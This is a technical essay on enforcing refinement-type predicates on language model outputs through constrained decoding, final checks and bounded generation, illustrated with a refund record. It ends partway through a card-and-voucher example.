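# Refinement types as output guarantees for language models: enforcing predicates on returned values by constrained decoding

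## Refinement types and how a language model produces a value

A refinement type is an ordinary data type together with a logical predicate, a yes-or-no condition that every value of the type must satisfy. It is written {v : T | P(v)}, where v stands for the value, T is the base type, and P is the predicate. For example, {v : int | 1 ≤ v ≤ 250} contains only the integers from 1 to 250. Programmers use refinement types to rule out errors before a program runs. If a function declares the type in this example as its return type and passes the type checker, every value it returns is an integer from 1 to 250.

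Language models now generate many of the values that programs use. A shop may use a model to read a customer's complaint and write a refund record, which a payment program then uses to pay the refund. The shop would like the amount in that record to have a refinement type too. Whether this is possible depends on how a type checker produces its result and how a model generates text, one small piece at a time.

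### How a checker proves a return type

Ordinary types let many errors through. Jhala and Vazou (2020) give examples in their tutorial *Refinement Types*: a divisor of type int may be zero, an array index of type int may fall outside the array, and a date made of three integers may name a day that its month does not have. Adding a predicate to the type rules out such errors, and the predicate may mention other values in the program. For example, the lookup function for an array x can require an index of type {v : int | 0 ≤ v < length(x)}.

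The checker analyzes the function's code without running it and infers a type that describes the result as precisely as possible. It then checks whether this type is a subtype of the declared one, meaning that every value of the first also belongs to the second. For two refinements of int, {v : int | p} is a subtype of {v : int | q} if p implies q for every integer v. The checker passes this implication to an SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas, for example about integers, can be satisfied.

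Take a function that deducts a handling fee of 15 dollars from a refund:

```
net : x:{v : int | 40 ≤ v ≤ 250} → {v : int | 1 ≤ v ≤ 250}
net(x) = let fee = 15 in x − fee
```

Under the rules that Jhala and Vazou set out, the proof has four steps.

1. The input type supplies a hypothesis, 40 ≤ x ≤ 250.
2. The constant 15 has the type {v : int | v = 15}, so the checker records that fee = 15.
3. Subtraction of b from a has the result type {v : int | v = a − b}. The body of the function therefore has the type {v : int | v = x − fee}.
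4. This type must be a subtype of the declared return type. Together with the hypotheses, that requirement is the formula

∀x. 40 ≤ x ≤ 250 ⇒ ∀fee. fee = 15 ⇒ ∀v. v = x − fee ⇒ 1 ≤ v ≤ 250

The solver looks for a counterexample, which would be a set of integers that satisfy all the hypotheses but violate the conclusion. None exists because v can only lie between 25 and 235, so the function has its declared type for every permitted input.

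If the programmer widens the input type to {v : int | 1 ≤ v ≤ 250}, the solver finds the counterexample x = 10, v = −5, and the checker rejects the function. Changing the function to return "if x > 15 then x − fee else 1" fixes this. The checker produces one formula per branch and adds that branch's condition to the hypotheses. In the first branch, x is at least 16, so v is between 1 and 235. In the second, v is 1. Both formulas hold, so the checker accepts the function.

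Jhala and Vazou deliberately restrict their predicates to linear arithmetic without quantifiers, plus functions such as length, about which the solver assumes only that equal inputs give equal outputs. The solver can always decide whether a formula in this fragment is valid, so a program's acceptance does not depend on one solver's heuristics. The proof also assumes that built-in operations behave as their types state. Because of this assumption, the checker accepts a function that adds one to its input and whose type says the result is greater than the input. On a machine with fixed-width integers, that type is wrong for the largest integer, since adding one to it gives a smaller number.

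### From declared subsets to the systems of 2026

Jhala and Vazou trace the idea of refinement types to Robert Cartwright's 1976 work on constraints for Lisp data, and the language Ada had integer range types by 1980. Tim Freeman and Frank Pfenning introduced the term "refinement types" in 1991 for subsets of a datatype that the programmer declares by their structure, which are narrower than arbitrary predicates. In his doctoral thesis, *Refinement Types for ML* (1994), Freeman divides lists into empty lists, one-element lists and longer lists. From that declaration, the system infers that a function returning the last cell of a list always returns a one-element list, so the compiler no longer needs to warn that code using the result omits the other cases. The programmer can declare only finitely many subsets, so inference has finitely many possibilities to search.

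Such declarations describe the shape of data. Later systems, among them DML, by Hongwei Xi and Pfenning, added arithmetic conditions. DML could prove array accesses safe, but annotations for the checker made up about 31% of the text of its benchmark programs. *Liquid Types*, a 2008 paper by Rondon, Kawaguchi and Jhala, reduced manual annotation to under 1% on the same benchmarks. The programmer supplies a few templates, such as 0 ≤ v or ? ≤ v, where the question mark stands for any program variable. For each unknown predicate, the system then finds the strongest combination of templates that satisfies all the subtyping constraints. For a function max(x, y), it infers on its own that the result is at least x and at least y. Refinement types have since reached Haskell, Rust, Java and other languages, and programmers have used F\*, a language with refinement types, to verify cryptographic code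 that runs in widely used web browsers.

Work in 2026 has gone in two directions, one of which is everyday use. In Liquid Haskell, the Haskell version of liquid types, the programmer writes refinements in special comments that a separate tool reads. In *First-Class Refinement Types for Scala*, Bovel, Kunčak and Odersky (2026) instead extend the Scala 3 compiler itself, so that "Int with x % 2 == 0" is a type like any other and takes part in inference and overloading. They also give a computer-checked proof that the core of the system is sound. In *Practical Range Refinement Types with Inference*, Aebi and Furia (2026) concentrate on integer ranges, and in their notation the refund type is [1..250].

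On the theoretical side, *CIRT* (Ferrarini, Kavvos and Vazou, 2026) constructs a mathematical model for refinement types that covers inductive types (lists, trees and other data that contain smaller data of the same kind) in combination with subtyping, polymorphism and the notion of equality that solvers use. The motivation is practical. Both Liquid Haskell and F\* once included an axiom that two functions are equal if they agree on all inputs, and this axiom turned out to be inconsistent in combination with subtyping and the solver's equality. In an inconsistent system one can prove "false", and from that any predicate for any value, so a refinement type is reliable only if its checker's theory is consistent.

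### What the promise leaves out

Many of these systems guarantee only partial correctness, which means that any result an expression returns satisfies its predicate, but the expression may never return one. In the Scala 3 system, an expression has the type {x : T with p(x)} if p(v) holds whenever the expression terminates with a value v. A function that loops forever meets this condition for every predicate, including "false". Bovel and colleagues chose this meaning because requiring termination proofs would deter users of a general-purpose language. They add that the looping function does no harm, because code that depends on its result never runs.

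That defence depends on the order of evaluation. Haskell is lazy, so it computes a value only when another computation needs it. *Focusing on Liquid Refinement Typing* (Economou, Krishnaswami and Dunfield, 2022) reproduces an example that made Liquid Haskell unsound. A program binds an unused variable to the result of a looping function whose return type is {v : Int | false}. The checker adds "false" to its hypotheses, which makes every implication hold trivially, so it accepts a later division by zero. At run time Haskell never evaluates the unused variable, so the program reaches the division and crashes. The remedy was to track termination. *Refinement Reflection* (2016) does this with a label in the type of each computation that provably terminates. The system of Economou and colleagues enforces termination throughout, and Ferrarini and colleagues exclude general recursion to preserve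 consistency.

For the shop, partial correctness would mean that any refund the payment program receives lies between 1 and 250 dollars. It may receive none.

### Values from outside the checked program

All these proofs start from the function's code, but some functions return values that their code does not determine. *Contracts for Higher-Order Functions* (Findler and Felleisen, 2002) mentions one that reads a number from a file and should return an integer between 0 and 99. No analysis of the function can prove that it does, because the file may contain anything.

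A contract is an executable condition on a function's arguments and results. The compiler inserts code that tests the condition whenever the program calls the function and whenever the function returns. The caller is at fault if an argument fails the test, and the function is at fault if the result fails. Contracts can express almost any condition that a program can compute, but they test only the values that occur in an actual run, so a defect may come to light only after the software is in use.

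A type checker can combine static proof with run-time tests. *Hybrid Type Checking* (Flanagan, 2006) describes a checker that handles a subtyping question in one of three ways. If it finds a proof, it accepts the code unchanged. If it finds a refutation, it rejects the program. If it runs out of time without finding either, it accepts the program and inserts a cast, a run-time test that the value satisfies the predicate of the expected type. Flanagan's example is a function that copies an n by m matrix into an array, which must have length n × m. If the code allocates m × n cells and the solver lacks the rule that multiplication is commutative, the checker inserts a redundant cast that never fails. If the code allocates m × m cells by mistake and the solver cannot refute it, the checker also inserts a cast. That cast fails on the first call for which m × m differs from n × m, which stops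 the faulty array from being passed on.

Once a value has passed the test, the rest of the program can rely on the predicate statically. In the Scala 3 system, a programmer can match a string against a refined type of valid identifiers. In the branch for a successful match, the string has that type, and the compiler uses the predicate in its proofs without testing again. The method runtimeChecked performs the same test and throws an exception on failure, while a plain cast skips the test, so the value may violate the predicate. The language of Aebi and Furia has an operator, written "!!", that similarly postpones a range check to run time. These tests need a predicate that the program can evaluate on a finished value. The program can test a refund record by reading an integer and comparing it with 1 and 250, but it cannot test a function this way because a function's behaviour extends over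 all its possible inputs.

A model's output can therefore enter a program with refinement types in the same way as a number from a file. The final check keeps invalid values out, but it runs only after the model has written the value. If the model has written 255, the check rejects it and the program is left without a valid refund. Preventing the error requires intervening while the model is writing.

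### Tokens, sampling and the mask

A language model produces text in tokens: words, parts of words, digits or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, which typically has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. The neural network takes the prompt and the tokens generated so far and computes a score zᵢ for every token i in the vocabulary. A standard formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

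pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

An ordinary program called the decoder then samples a token, which means drawing one at random according to the network's probabilities. It appends the token to the text and runs the network again, stopping when it draws a special end token or reaches a length limit. A setting called temperature makes the draw more or less random, and at temperature zero the decoder always takes the most probable token. The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it.

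In the example that runs through the following sections, a customer has ordered three items: A for 40 dollars, B for 90 and C for 120. A program holds these prices and the customer's complaint. It prompts a model for a record with the items to refund and the amount, for instance:

```
{"items":["B","C"],"refund":210}
```

The whole order cost 250 dollars, so the program requires a record r with 1 ≤ r.refund ≤ 250. This predicate is probably weaker than the shop wants, because it accepts a refund of 250 dollars for items B and C, which together cost 210. A stricter predicate would require the refund to equal the sum of the chosen items' prices.

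Constrained decoding enforces a predicate during generation. Before each draw the decoder determines a mask, the set M of tokens that it allows at this step. Every other token gets probability zero, and the decoder rescales the rest so that they again add up to one:

p′ᵢ = pᵢ / Σⱼ∈M pⱼ for tokens i in M

Suppose that the vocabulary splits numbers into single digits, that the format has no optional spaces, and that the decoder enforces the range from 1 to 250. The text generated so far, the prefix, is

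```
{"items":["A","B","C"],"refund":25
```

and the model divides all its probability for the next token among five candidates. (The figures are invented for illustration.)

| Next token | Amount written | Model's probability | In the mask | Probability after masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250 | 0.45 | yes | 0.75 |
| 5 | 255 | 0.30 | no | 0 |
| } | 25, record closed | 0.15 | yes | 0.25 |
| . | 25 and a fraction | 0.06 | no | 0 |
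| 9 | 259 | 0.04 | no | 0 |

The two tokens the mask allows have a combined probability of 0.60, and dividing each probability by 0.60 gives 0.75 and 0.25, which keeps their ratio at three to one. Without the mask, the decoder would have taken the amount past 250 with probability 0.34 at this step. If it draws the 0, the next mask must exclude all further digits, since 2500 is out of range, and allow only the closing brace. After the brace, the mask allows only the end token. Masking does not change the model's weights, the learned numbers inside the network. In practice, the decoder often gets the same result by setting the blocked tokens' scores to minus infinity before applying softmax.

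### No code on which to prove the predicate

The function "net" has a line that sets the fee to 15, and the checker turns this line into a hypothesis. A language model has no corresponding line about refunds. A checker could prove a few things about the code that runs the network, for example that every step returns the number of an existing token. But the same code runs for every prompt, and the amount it produces depends on billions of weights, none of which corresponds to a fact about the refund that the checker could pass to a solver.

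Softmax gives every token a probability greater than zero, so an unmasked model that samples from its full distribution has some chance of producing "refund":300. The claim that every output lies between 1 and 250 is therefore false, not just unproven. A programmer could still declare the call to the model as a built-in operation with return type {v : int | 1 ≤ v ≤ 250}. The checker would then accept the payment program based on a false assumption.

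Two works from 2026 apply type theory to systems that use language models, but not to how the model generates its output. *$\lambda_A$* (2026), a formal calculus for programs composed of model calls, includes refinement types but gives the inputs and outputs of every model the plain type of token sequences. It covers only temperature zero, where each call yields a single string, and leaves probabilities to future work. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) concerns agents, in which a model issues commands to software tools. Its static analyser examines the scripts that accompany the model but cannot check commands that the model itself emits, so the work places a refinement type at the interface between model and tools to reject any command outside a permitted set before it takes effect.

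The guarantee for the refund record also has to come from code outside the model, such as the decoder and the check on the finished record.

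## Choosing which guarantee to claim

When a program asks a language model for a value that satisfies a predicate P, "guaranteed output" can mean four different promises:

- Soundness: every value that the program returns satisfies P.
- Guaranteed return: every call ends with a value.
- Completeness: the program can still return every value that satisfies P and that the model could have produced.
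- Preserved proportions: among the values that satisfy P, the program keeps the relative probabilities that the model gave them. If the model is three times as likely to write a refund of 210 dollars as one of 250, so is the program.

Let Pr(y) be the probability that the unconstrained model produces y, and let p, the validity probability, be the probability that its output satisfies P. When a program that preserves proportions returns a value, that value is y with probability Pr(y)/p for each y that satisfies P, which is the model's distribution conditioned on P.

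Three simple programs for the refund record show how the promises come apart, assuming a model that always finishes its record.

| Program | Soundness | Guaranteed return | Completeness | Preserved proportions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the model's record unchecked | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Ignores the model and always refunds 40 dollars for item A | yes | yes | no | no |
| Checks the model's record once and reports a failure if it violates P | yes | no | yes | yes |

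The program that checks once provides partial correctness, like many refinement type systems.

### A general decoding algorithm

Nagy, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ChopChop*, describe constrained decoding in a form that fits any predicate on finished text. Besides the model, the algorithm needs the predicate P and a prefix test, the procedure that decides whether some continuation of an unfinished text satisfies P. In slightly simplified notation, it runs as follows:

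```
1  worklist = [(empty text, 1)]
2  while worklist is not empty:
3      take one entry (s, q) out of worklist
4      if s ends with the end token:
5          if P(s without the end token): return s without the end token
6      else if prefix_test(s):
7          for each token t: add (s + t, q × probability of t after s)
8  return failure
```

Line 1 creates a list whose only entry is the empty text, with probability 1. Each entry pairs a text with the probability that the model's output begins with that text. Line 2 repeats the steps below it while entries remain.

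The decoding strategy determines which entry line 3 removes. When sampling, the program draws at random from the longest texts, in proportion to their probabilities. It also drops the alternatives to earlier tokens as it moves on, so it never goes back to them. When decoding greedily, it takes the most probable continuation of the text it last extended.

Lines 4 and 5 deal with finished texts. The program removes the end token, evaluates P and returns the text if P holds. Otherwise the loop continues without that entry. Lines 6 and 7 deal with unfinished texts. If the prefix test accepts the text, the program adds one new entry for every token in the vocabulary; otherwise it adds nothing. The program reaches line 8 only when it has run out of entries.

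After the earlier prefix ending in `"refund":25`, the mask allowed only the 0 and the closing brace. If line 3 draws the 5, the prefix test rejects 255, and the program draws again from the other candidates. If the program repeats this until the test accepts a token, it chooses the 0 and the brace with the same probabilities as a decoder that computes the whole mask in advance, so the algorithm covers both designs.

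### Soundness needs only a correct final check

Nagy and colleagues first prove that the algorithm is sound if the check of P in line 5 is correct. Their proof is that line 5 is the only line that returns a text, and it does so only after P has evaluated to true for that text.

This argument does not rely on the prefix test, so the algorithm is sound even if the test is wrong. If a programmer forgets the upper limit and the test accepts 255, the model may finish a record with that amount, but line 5 discards it. The algorithm stays sound even if the test accepts everything, which reduces it to plain generation followed by a check, or rejects everything, which makes every call fail. To ensure soundness, a programmer therefore has to verify only the few lines that evaluate P on a finished record, and can leave the much harder prefix test unverified.

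Without the final check, soundness depends on the prefix test and also on how generation stops. Collura, Tit and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Within Your Bounds*, point out that a decoder can keep every prefix completable and still return invalid text, because it may reach its token limit before the text is complete. For example, the limit may cut off a record here:

```
{"items":["B","C"],"refund":21
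```

If a tolerant parser adds the missing brace, the range check passes and the customer gets 21 dollars instead of 210. Line 4 prevents this by sending a text to the final check only if the model has produced the end token.

### Why random draws do not weaken soundness

Soundness means that every value y that the program returns satisfies P(y). This statement involves no probability. Random draws decide which path the program takes through the algorithm, but every path to a returned value passes through line 5. The proof also makes no assumption about the model, so it holds at any temperature, after the shop switches to a different model, and when a customer writes a complaint to manipulate the model.

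A measured success rate is a different kind of claim because it applies only to the conditions tested. If the shop finds that 99% of refunds were in range during a trial, it will have to measure again if the model, the settings or the kinds of complaints change.

Sampling can break the other guarantees. The program may draw one more list item at every step and never finish, which breaks guaranteed return. Completeness requires that some sequence of draws reach each satisfying value, and a sampler that cuts off unlikely tokens may make some of those values unreachable. Preserved proportions concerns the probabilities themselves, so changing them at even one step can break it.

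### Completeness relative to the sampling method

Nagy and colleagues first define an algorithm as complete if it has a nonzero chance of returning each text that satisfies P. Common decoding methods fail this standard even without a constraint. Greedy decoding, for instance, produces only one output per prompt. Nagy and colleagues therefore define completeness relative to a decoding method. A constrained decoder is complete in this sense if it returns every satisfying text at least as often as an unconstrained decoder using the same method.

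The proof covers two widely used methods. In top-k sampling, the decoder chooses from the k most probable next tokens. In top-p sampling, it chooses from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose combined probability exceeds a threshold. The proof assumes that the prefix test never rejects a completable prefix. An exact test meets this condition, and so does a lenient one, which also accepts some prefixes that cannot be completed. A strict test does not, because it rejects some completable prefixes.

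The proof follows one unconstrained run that ends in a satisfying text y. Every prefix of y is completable because y completes it, so the prefix test accepts each one. The constrained decoder can therefore make the same run with the same probability. Summing over all runs that end in y shows that the constrained decoder returns y with at least its unconstrained probability.

Top-2 sampling after `"refund":25` shows the effect. Without a constraint, the decoder samples from only the tokens 0 and 5, which have probabilities 0.45 and 0.30, so it draws the 0 with probability 0.60. With the constraint, the first draw has the same probabilities, but if the decoder draws the 5, the test rejects it. The closing brace (0.15) then moves into the top two, and the decoder draws again, choosing the 0 with probability 0.75. In total, the 0 has probability 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.75 = 0.90. The brace has the remaining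 0.10, although unconstrained top-2 sampling could not have chosen it here.

Greedy decoding is top-k sampling with k = 1, and an appendix of the paper confirms that the result covers it. If the unconstrained greedy output satisfies P, the constrained decoder returns the same output, but greedy decoding lacks absolute completeness.

The result does not cover beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the most probable partial texts and extends them in parallel. When the prefix test removes one, another takes its place and may become the output. Suppose the model has chosen items B and C and is about to write the amount. It assigns probability 0.5 to a minus sign, 0.3 to the digit 2 and 0.2 to the digit 9. After the minus sign, four digits are equally likely. The 2 leads to 210 in 60% of cases and to 250 in 40%, and the 9 always leads to 90.

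Without the constraint, a deterministic beam search of width two keeps the minus sign and the 2. It returns 210, with probability 0.18, because no negative amount has a probability above 0.125. With the constraint, the prefix test removes the minus sign, and the 9 takes its place in the beam. The search then returns 90, with probability 0.20. The constraint has replaced one record that satisfies the predicate with another, although the original amount was correct for items B and C.

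Authors apply "sound" and "complete" to both decoders and prefix tests, so the terms need care. Nagy and colleagues call a prefix test sound if every prefix it accepts is completable. *AGDecode* (2026) describes a decoder that derives a set of constraints from each prefix and uses a decision procedure to check whether they can be satisfied. Its soundness theorem is that no valid completion exists if the constraints are unsatisfiable. Its completeness theorem is that the constraints remain satisfiable for every prefix of a valid output. Except when the decision procedure gives no answer, both theorems mean that the test never blocks a completable prefix. This is the condition for completeness under sampling, but neither theorem rules out a lenient test, which also accepts some prefixes that cannot be completed.

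For some predicates, a programmer has to choose between a lenient prefix test, which lets through some invalid values, and a strict one, which blocks some valid values. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) notes that for programming languages with complex type systems, no prefix test avoids both errors. The final check removes the invalid values but cannot restore the blocked ones.

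### More probable, but not in proportion

Completeness relative to a sampling method allows the probabilities of satisfying values to rise by different amounts. Take a decoder with an exact prefix test that samples from the full distribution, and let mₜ be the combined probability of the tokens that it allows at step t on the way to y. Masking divides by mₜ at each step, so the decoder returns y with probability

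Pr(y) / (m₁ · m₂ · … · mₙ)

No factor exceeds 1, so this is at least Pr(y), consistent with the completeness result. Proportions are preserved only if the product equals p for every satisfying value, which is generally not the case because different values lead through different masks. Nagy and colleagues acknowledge that constrained decoding skews the model's distribution and leave the remedy to other work.

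### Coverage types: completeness as a type

An ordinary refinement type cannot express completeness, the guarantee that the decoder can return every valid value. A decoder whose prefix test wrongly blocks one-digit and two-digit amounts still returns only values between 1 and 250, but it can no longer return the correct refund for item A or item B alone.

*Covering All the Bases* (Zhou, Mishra and colleagues, 2023) introduces coverage types for software testing, where a generator of random inputs should be able to produce every valid input. An expression has the coverage type [v : int | φ(v)] if it can produce every integer that satisfies φ. It has the ordinary refinement type {v : int | φ(v)} if it can produce only integers that satisfy φ. The constant 1 has the type {v : int | v = 1 or v = 2}, but it lacks the corresponding coverage type because it never produces 2. A generator of arbitrary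 integers has the type [v : int | v = 1] but not {v : int | v = 1}, because it can produce 1 but also other integers.

Coverage types reverse the subtyping of ordinary refinement types. A programmer can always weaken the predicate of an ordinary refinement type, because the larger set still contains every value the program might return. With a coverage type, the programmer can always strengthen the predicate instead, because a generator that covers all integers also covers the even ones.

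One of their examples has the same structure as a model with a final check. The function draws an arbitrary integer n, returns it if it is even and otherwise stops with an error. To establish that it covers the even numbers, the checker proves in essence

∀v. v is even ⇒ ∃n. n is even ∧ v = n

An ordinary refinement check would require every n to satisfy a property. Here one suitable n is enough for each v, and the branch that ends in an error doesn't violate the type. If we replace the integer generator with a language model, we get the program that checks a refund record once. That program has the coverage type [r : Record | 1 ≤ r.refund ≤ 250] if the model can produce every such record. Softmax supports this assumption when the decoder samples from the full distribution. Top-k sampling breaks it, and so does a length limit too short for some records.

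Zhou and colleagues require only that each basic generator give every value in its range some chance of occurring. Their types carry no information about frequencies, so they can express that a generator is complete but not that it preserves proportions. Termination also matters more than it does for ordinary refinement types. A coverage type guarantees that a function can produce certain values, which is false if the function loops forever, so their rules admit only recursive functions that terminate.

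A program with both types {v : T | P(v)} and [v : T | P(v)] can return every value of type T that satisfies P, and no others. If a generator misses some valid values, a programmer can sometimes automate the repair. *We've Got You Covered* (2025) presents an algorithm that infers which valid values a generator misses and extends the generator to produce them.

### Returning a value before the tokens run out

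A prefix test alone does not guarantee that generation ends. The range predicate allows repeated items, so a model could continue a list with "A","A","A" indefinitely. Every prefix of this text is completable, but the model never finishes the record. *Lookahead-then-Verify* (2026) calls a constraint reliable if the output remains completable at every step, but notes that this definition, like most earlier ones, ignores the maximum length. A decoder can therefore be reliable in this sense and still run out of tokens in the middle of a record.

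Collura and colleagues address this for context-free grammars, the kind of rules that define the syntax of JSON and database queries. Before generation, their program computes an upper bound on the number of tokens needed to finish from each state of the grammar. During generation, the decoder keeps a candidate only if its bound fits within the remaining tokens. In the example with repeated items, the decoder would stop adding entries while it still had room to close the list and write an amount.

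The decoder provably returns only outputs that conform to the grammar, and it provably returns at least one if the initial bound fits within the token limit. If a candidate can be finished within the remaining tokens, calculating its bound also produces a specific way to finish it. The decoder always includes the first token of that continuation among its options, so at least one candidate can still be finished in time after this step. The same argument applies at each later step until the text is complete.

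This decoder is sound and guaranteed to return, but does not provide the other two guarantees. It explores a limited number of candidates, so it may miss some valid outputs, and it raises the scores of some tokens to steer the text towards completion, which changes the relative probabilities of the outputs.

A programmer who knows one satisfying value in advance can guarantee a return more simply, by having the program fall back on that value whenever generation fails. For refunds this would be a mistake, since a fixed record of 40 dollars for item A satisfies the range predicate but may have nothing to do with the complaint. An explicit failure is safer because the shop can pass the complaint to an employee.

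### A value or a failure

One can object that all this amounts to a run-time check and that refinement types promise more, namely a proof before the program runs. The objection is right about the model, whose output no checker can predict. But a checker can prove something about the code around it. Here the function "ask" calls the model and applies the final check:

```
ask : Complaint → {r : Record | 1 ≤ r.refund ≤ 250} or Failure
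ask(c) = match parse(model(c)) with
           a record r with 1 ≤ r.refund ≤ 250  →  r
           anything else                       →  Failure
```

The checker correctly assumes that the model's output is plain text. In the first branch, the match condition is exactly the required predicate, so the declared return type holds for every model.

Before the program runs, the compiler can also report if the code that calls "ask" doesn't handle a failure. Where the call has succeeded, the checker can rely on the amount being between 1 and 250 dollars. If the program then deducts the 15-dollar handling fee with the corrected version of "net", the checker can prove that the payment is between 1 and 235 dollars.

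The predicate must remain true after the check. If the upper limit were a variable that another part of the program could lower, a record might pass the check but exceed the limit by the time of payment. The Scala 3 system of Bovel and colleagues rejects predicates that mention such variables. It does not yet verify that the functions a predicate calls have no side effects, so the programmer has to ensure this.

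Several systems that call language models return results in this form. The calculus *λ_A* (Liu, 2026) includes a guard, which runs a computation and tests its result against a predicate. A proof assistant has checked the type safety theorem, which is that a well-typed program either produces a value of its type or stops at a failed guard. A companion theorem limits the number of iterations of any loop, provided that every model call terminates, which an overloaded service may not ensure.

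Liu suggests that the restriction to temperature zero fits most practice, because 72% of the surveyed configurations that set a temperature use 0.3 or less. However, output at 0.3 is still random. The restriction matters little for type safety, because the proof does not depend on which string the model returns. Probabilities would matter for a claim about how often a guard fails. Liu leaves richer, dependent refinements, such as "output must be valid JSON", to future work.

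*LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to code that a model writes while a program is running. Calling agent[T] prompts the model for Scala code that produces a value of type T. The compiler checks the code before any of it runs, and if the check fails, the model receives the error messages and tries again. If the attempts run out, the call throws an exception. A variant, agentSafe[T], instead returns either the value or the compiler's messages, so the programmer can handle the failure at that point. In one benchmark, the compiler rejected 8.6% of the generated snippets.

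In *Type-Compliant Adaptation Cascades*, Lin, Peng and colleagues (2025) use a function called "parse" to turn a model's text into an object of the required type or an error. The function may be any computable test, even a judgment by another model. They define an unnormalized distribution that keeps Pr(y) for each valid text y and assigns zero to all others. For a single model call, this distribution sums to the validity probability p, and the remaining 1 − p is the probability of an error.

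Training small additions to the model then raises p. In one experiment with mathematics problems and a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, the share of outputs that failed to parse fell from 83% after the first round of training to 0.4% after the fourth. On separate validation problems, the estimated valid share later reached about 99.5%. Soundness still comes from "parse", which catches the remaining errors. Training changes the model, so the outputs no longer follow the original model's proportions.

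The type "a value or a failure" does not answer part of the objection, because a function that fails on every call also has this type. *A Gradual Probabilistic Lambda Calculus* (Toro, Olmedo and Ye, 2026) studies types that include the probability of each kind of result. In its example, a login function must be available 95% of the time but relies on a service that returns an error in 10% of calls. The service has the type {Bool 90/100, Error503 10/100}, which conflicts with the required {Bool 95/100, Error503 5/100}. The paper's language also accepts unknown probabilities and checks at run time whether any choice of those probabilities would satisfy all the requirements. For a refund assistant, the probabilities in such a type would have to come from measurements of the model.

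### What the shop should claim

Soundness is essential for payments, and the final check provides it with little overhead. The shop should combine this check with limits on tokens, attempts and waiting time, so that every call ends in a record or a reported failure. The shop can then claim that any refund the payment program receives is between 1 and 250 dollars, whatever the model outputs, and that an employee handles the complaint if no valid record arrives.

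Completeness should have its own test, because a prefix test that blocks legitimate refunds produces no invalid records, so that error may go unnoticed. Preserved proportions matter most when someone uses the frequencies of the outputs. For example, a researcher who generates a thousand refund records to estimate how often a model grants a full refund needs this guarantee, because a mask could change the estimate even if every record is valid.

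## Deciding whether the predicate can be tested on partial output

The final check evaluates P on one finished value. At every step, the prefix test has to decide a question that can be far harder:

completable(s) = there is a text w such that P holds for s followed by w

Here w ranges over everything the model could still write, which is usually an infinite set. Before building a mask, a programmer must therefore find out whether any program can answer this question for the chosen predicate, and how much computation it would need.

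Applying P to the prefix as if it were finished does not work, because a prefix that fails P may still have a continuation that satisfies it. In an example from Nagy and colleagues, a model must write a sum of odd integers with an even total. The prefix "1+2" seems to break the rule because 2 is even, but the model can still continue it to "1+221". After "1+2+", the 2 can no longer change, so no continuation can satisfy the rule.

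### Classes of predicate

The table sorts predicates by the difficulty of the prefix question.

| Class | Example | Check of a finished value | Prefix test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite sets and ranges | The refund lies between 1 and 250 | A comparison | A lookup in a table prepared in advance |
| Nested structure | Every bracket closes, at any depth | One pass over the text | The same pass, with a stack of open brackets |
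| Relations between fields | The refund equals the sum of the chosen items | An addition | An addition or a search, depending on field order |
| Arithmetic on several unwritten numbers | Card payment and voucher add up to the refund | An addition | A call to a solver |
| Properties undecidable on prefixes | A program halts within n steps | A run of n steps | No algorithm is always right |
| Properties without a formal definition | The refund is fair | No agreed procedure | None |

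Ranges and finite sets are easy to check on a prefix because a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states, can track everything relevant in it. Nested structures, such as lists that contain lists, need more memory, which a stack provides. Exact prefix tests exist for context-free grammars, which describe these structures.

No program can check the predicates in the last class, such as whether a refund is fair or an explanation is true, even on complete output. A developer has to substitute a measurable condition or someone's judgment. For the classes in between, it is practical to check the complete output, but whether a prefix can also be tested needs closer study.

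### The refund example in two field orders

The stricter refund predicate requires that the list contain at least one item and no item twice, and that the refund equal the sum of the chosen items' prices. The final check adds at most three numbers. How much computation the prefix test needs depends on which field the model writes first.

If the items come first, the decoder knows the sum before the amount begins:

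```
{"items":["B","C"],"refund":
```

The sum is 210, so the mask allows only 2, then 1, then 0, then the closing brace. The model can no longer affect the amount, so the decoder does not need to run it. *Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference* (Asadulaev, 2026) describes an engine that adds such forced text without extra runs of the model. In six data-extraction tasks, 31% of the tokens were forced. Within the list, the test only has to block repeated items and a comma after the third item.

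If the refund comes first, the decoder must know which totals are possible. This is the subset sum problem: given some numbers, can a selection of them add up to a given total? A program can build the set of totals item by item:

1. Before any item, the only total is 0.
2. Item A adds 40.
3. Item B adds 90 to each total so far, which gives 90 and 130.
4. Item C adds 120 to each of these four totals, which gives 120, 160, 210 and 250.

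Without the 0, which stands for an empty list, the possible refunds are 40, 90, 120, 130, 160, 210 and 250. The mask follows from their digits:

| Digits written | Tokens allowed next |
|---|---|
| none | 1, 2, 4, 9 |
| 1 | 2, 3, 6 |
| 2 | 1, 5 |
| 4 or 9 | 0 |
| 12, 13, 16, 21 or 25 | 0 |
| a possible refund | the comma before the items |

After a 2, the range predicate allows any digit, because 20 to 29 all lie between 1 and 250, but the sum predicate allows only 1 and 5.

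Three items have seven non-empty selections, but 30 items have more than a billion. Many selections share a total, so building the totals item by item avoids listing every selection. If the order costs 1,000 dollars and prices are in whole cents, there are at most 100,001 totals, and 30 items take about three million additions. A computer can do this quickly, but the work grows tenfold with every extra digit in the amounts. Subset sum is NP-complete, so a method that is fast even with both many items and long numbers would also give fast solutions to many other problems that have no known fast method.

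Field order also changes what the model chooses. If the items come first, the model chooses them and they determine the amount. If the refund comes first, the model chooses one of seven amounts, each of which matches only one set of items. Suppose the customer is owed a refund for B and C, but the model has added the prices wrongly and is about to write 200. The mask blocks the 0 after the 2. If the decoder then draws a 5, the amount becomes 250, and the mask forces all three items into the list. The record satisfies the predicate, but the customer gets a refund for an item that had nothing wrong with it.

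JSON attaches no meaning to field order, so the programmer can choose it. It is better to put the fields that the model has to judge before the fields derived from them, which here means putting the items before the refund.

### When the prefix question needs a search

Sometimes several numbers are still open, whatever the order. Suppose that the record splits the refund between the customer's card and a voucher, and that the voucher may be at most half the card payment. The decoder has written

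```
{"refund":210,"card":1
```

and needs to know which digits may follow. For each candidate it has to decide whether there are whole numbers c and v with

c + v = 210, v ≥ 0, 2v ≤ c, and c begins with the digits written so far.

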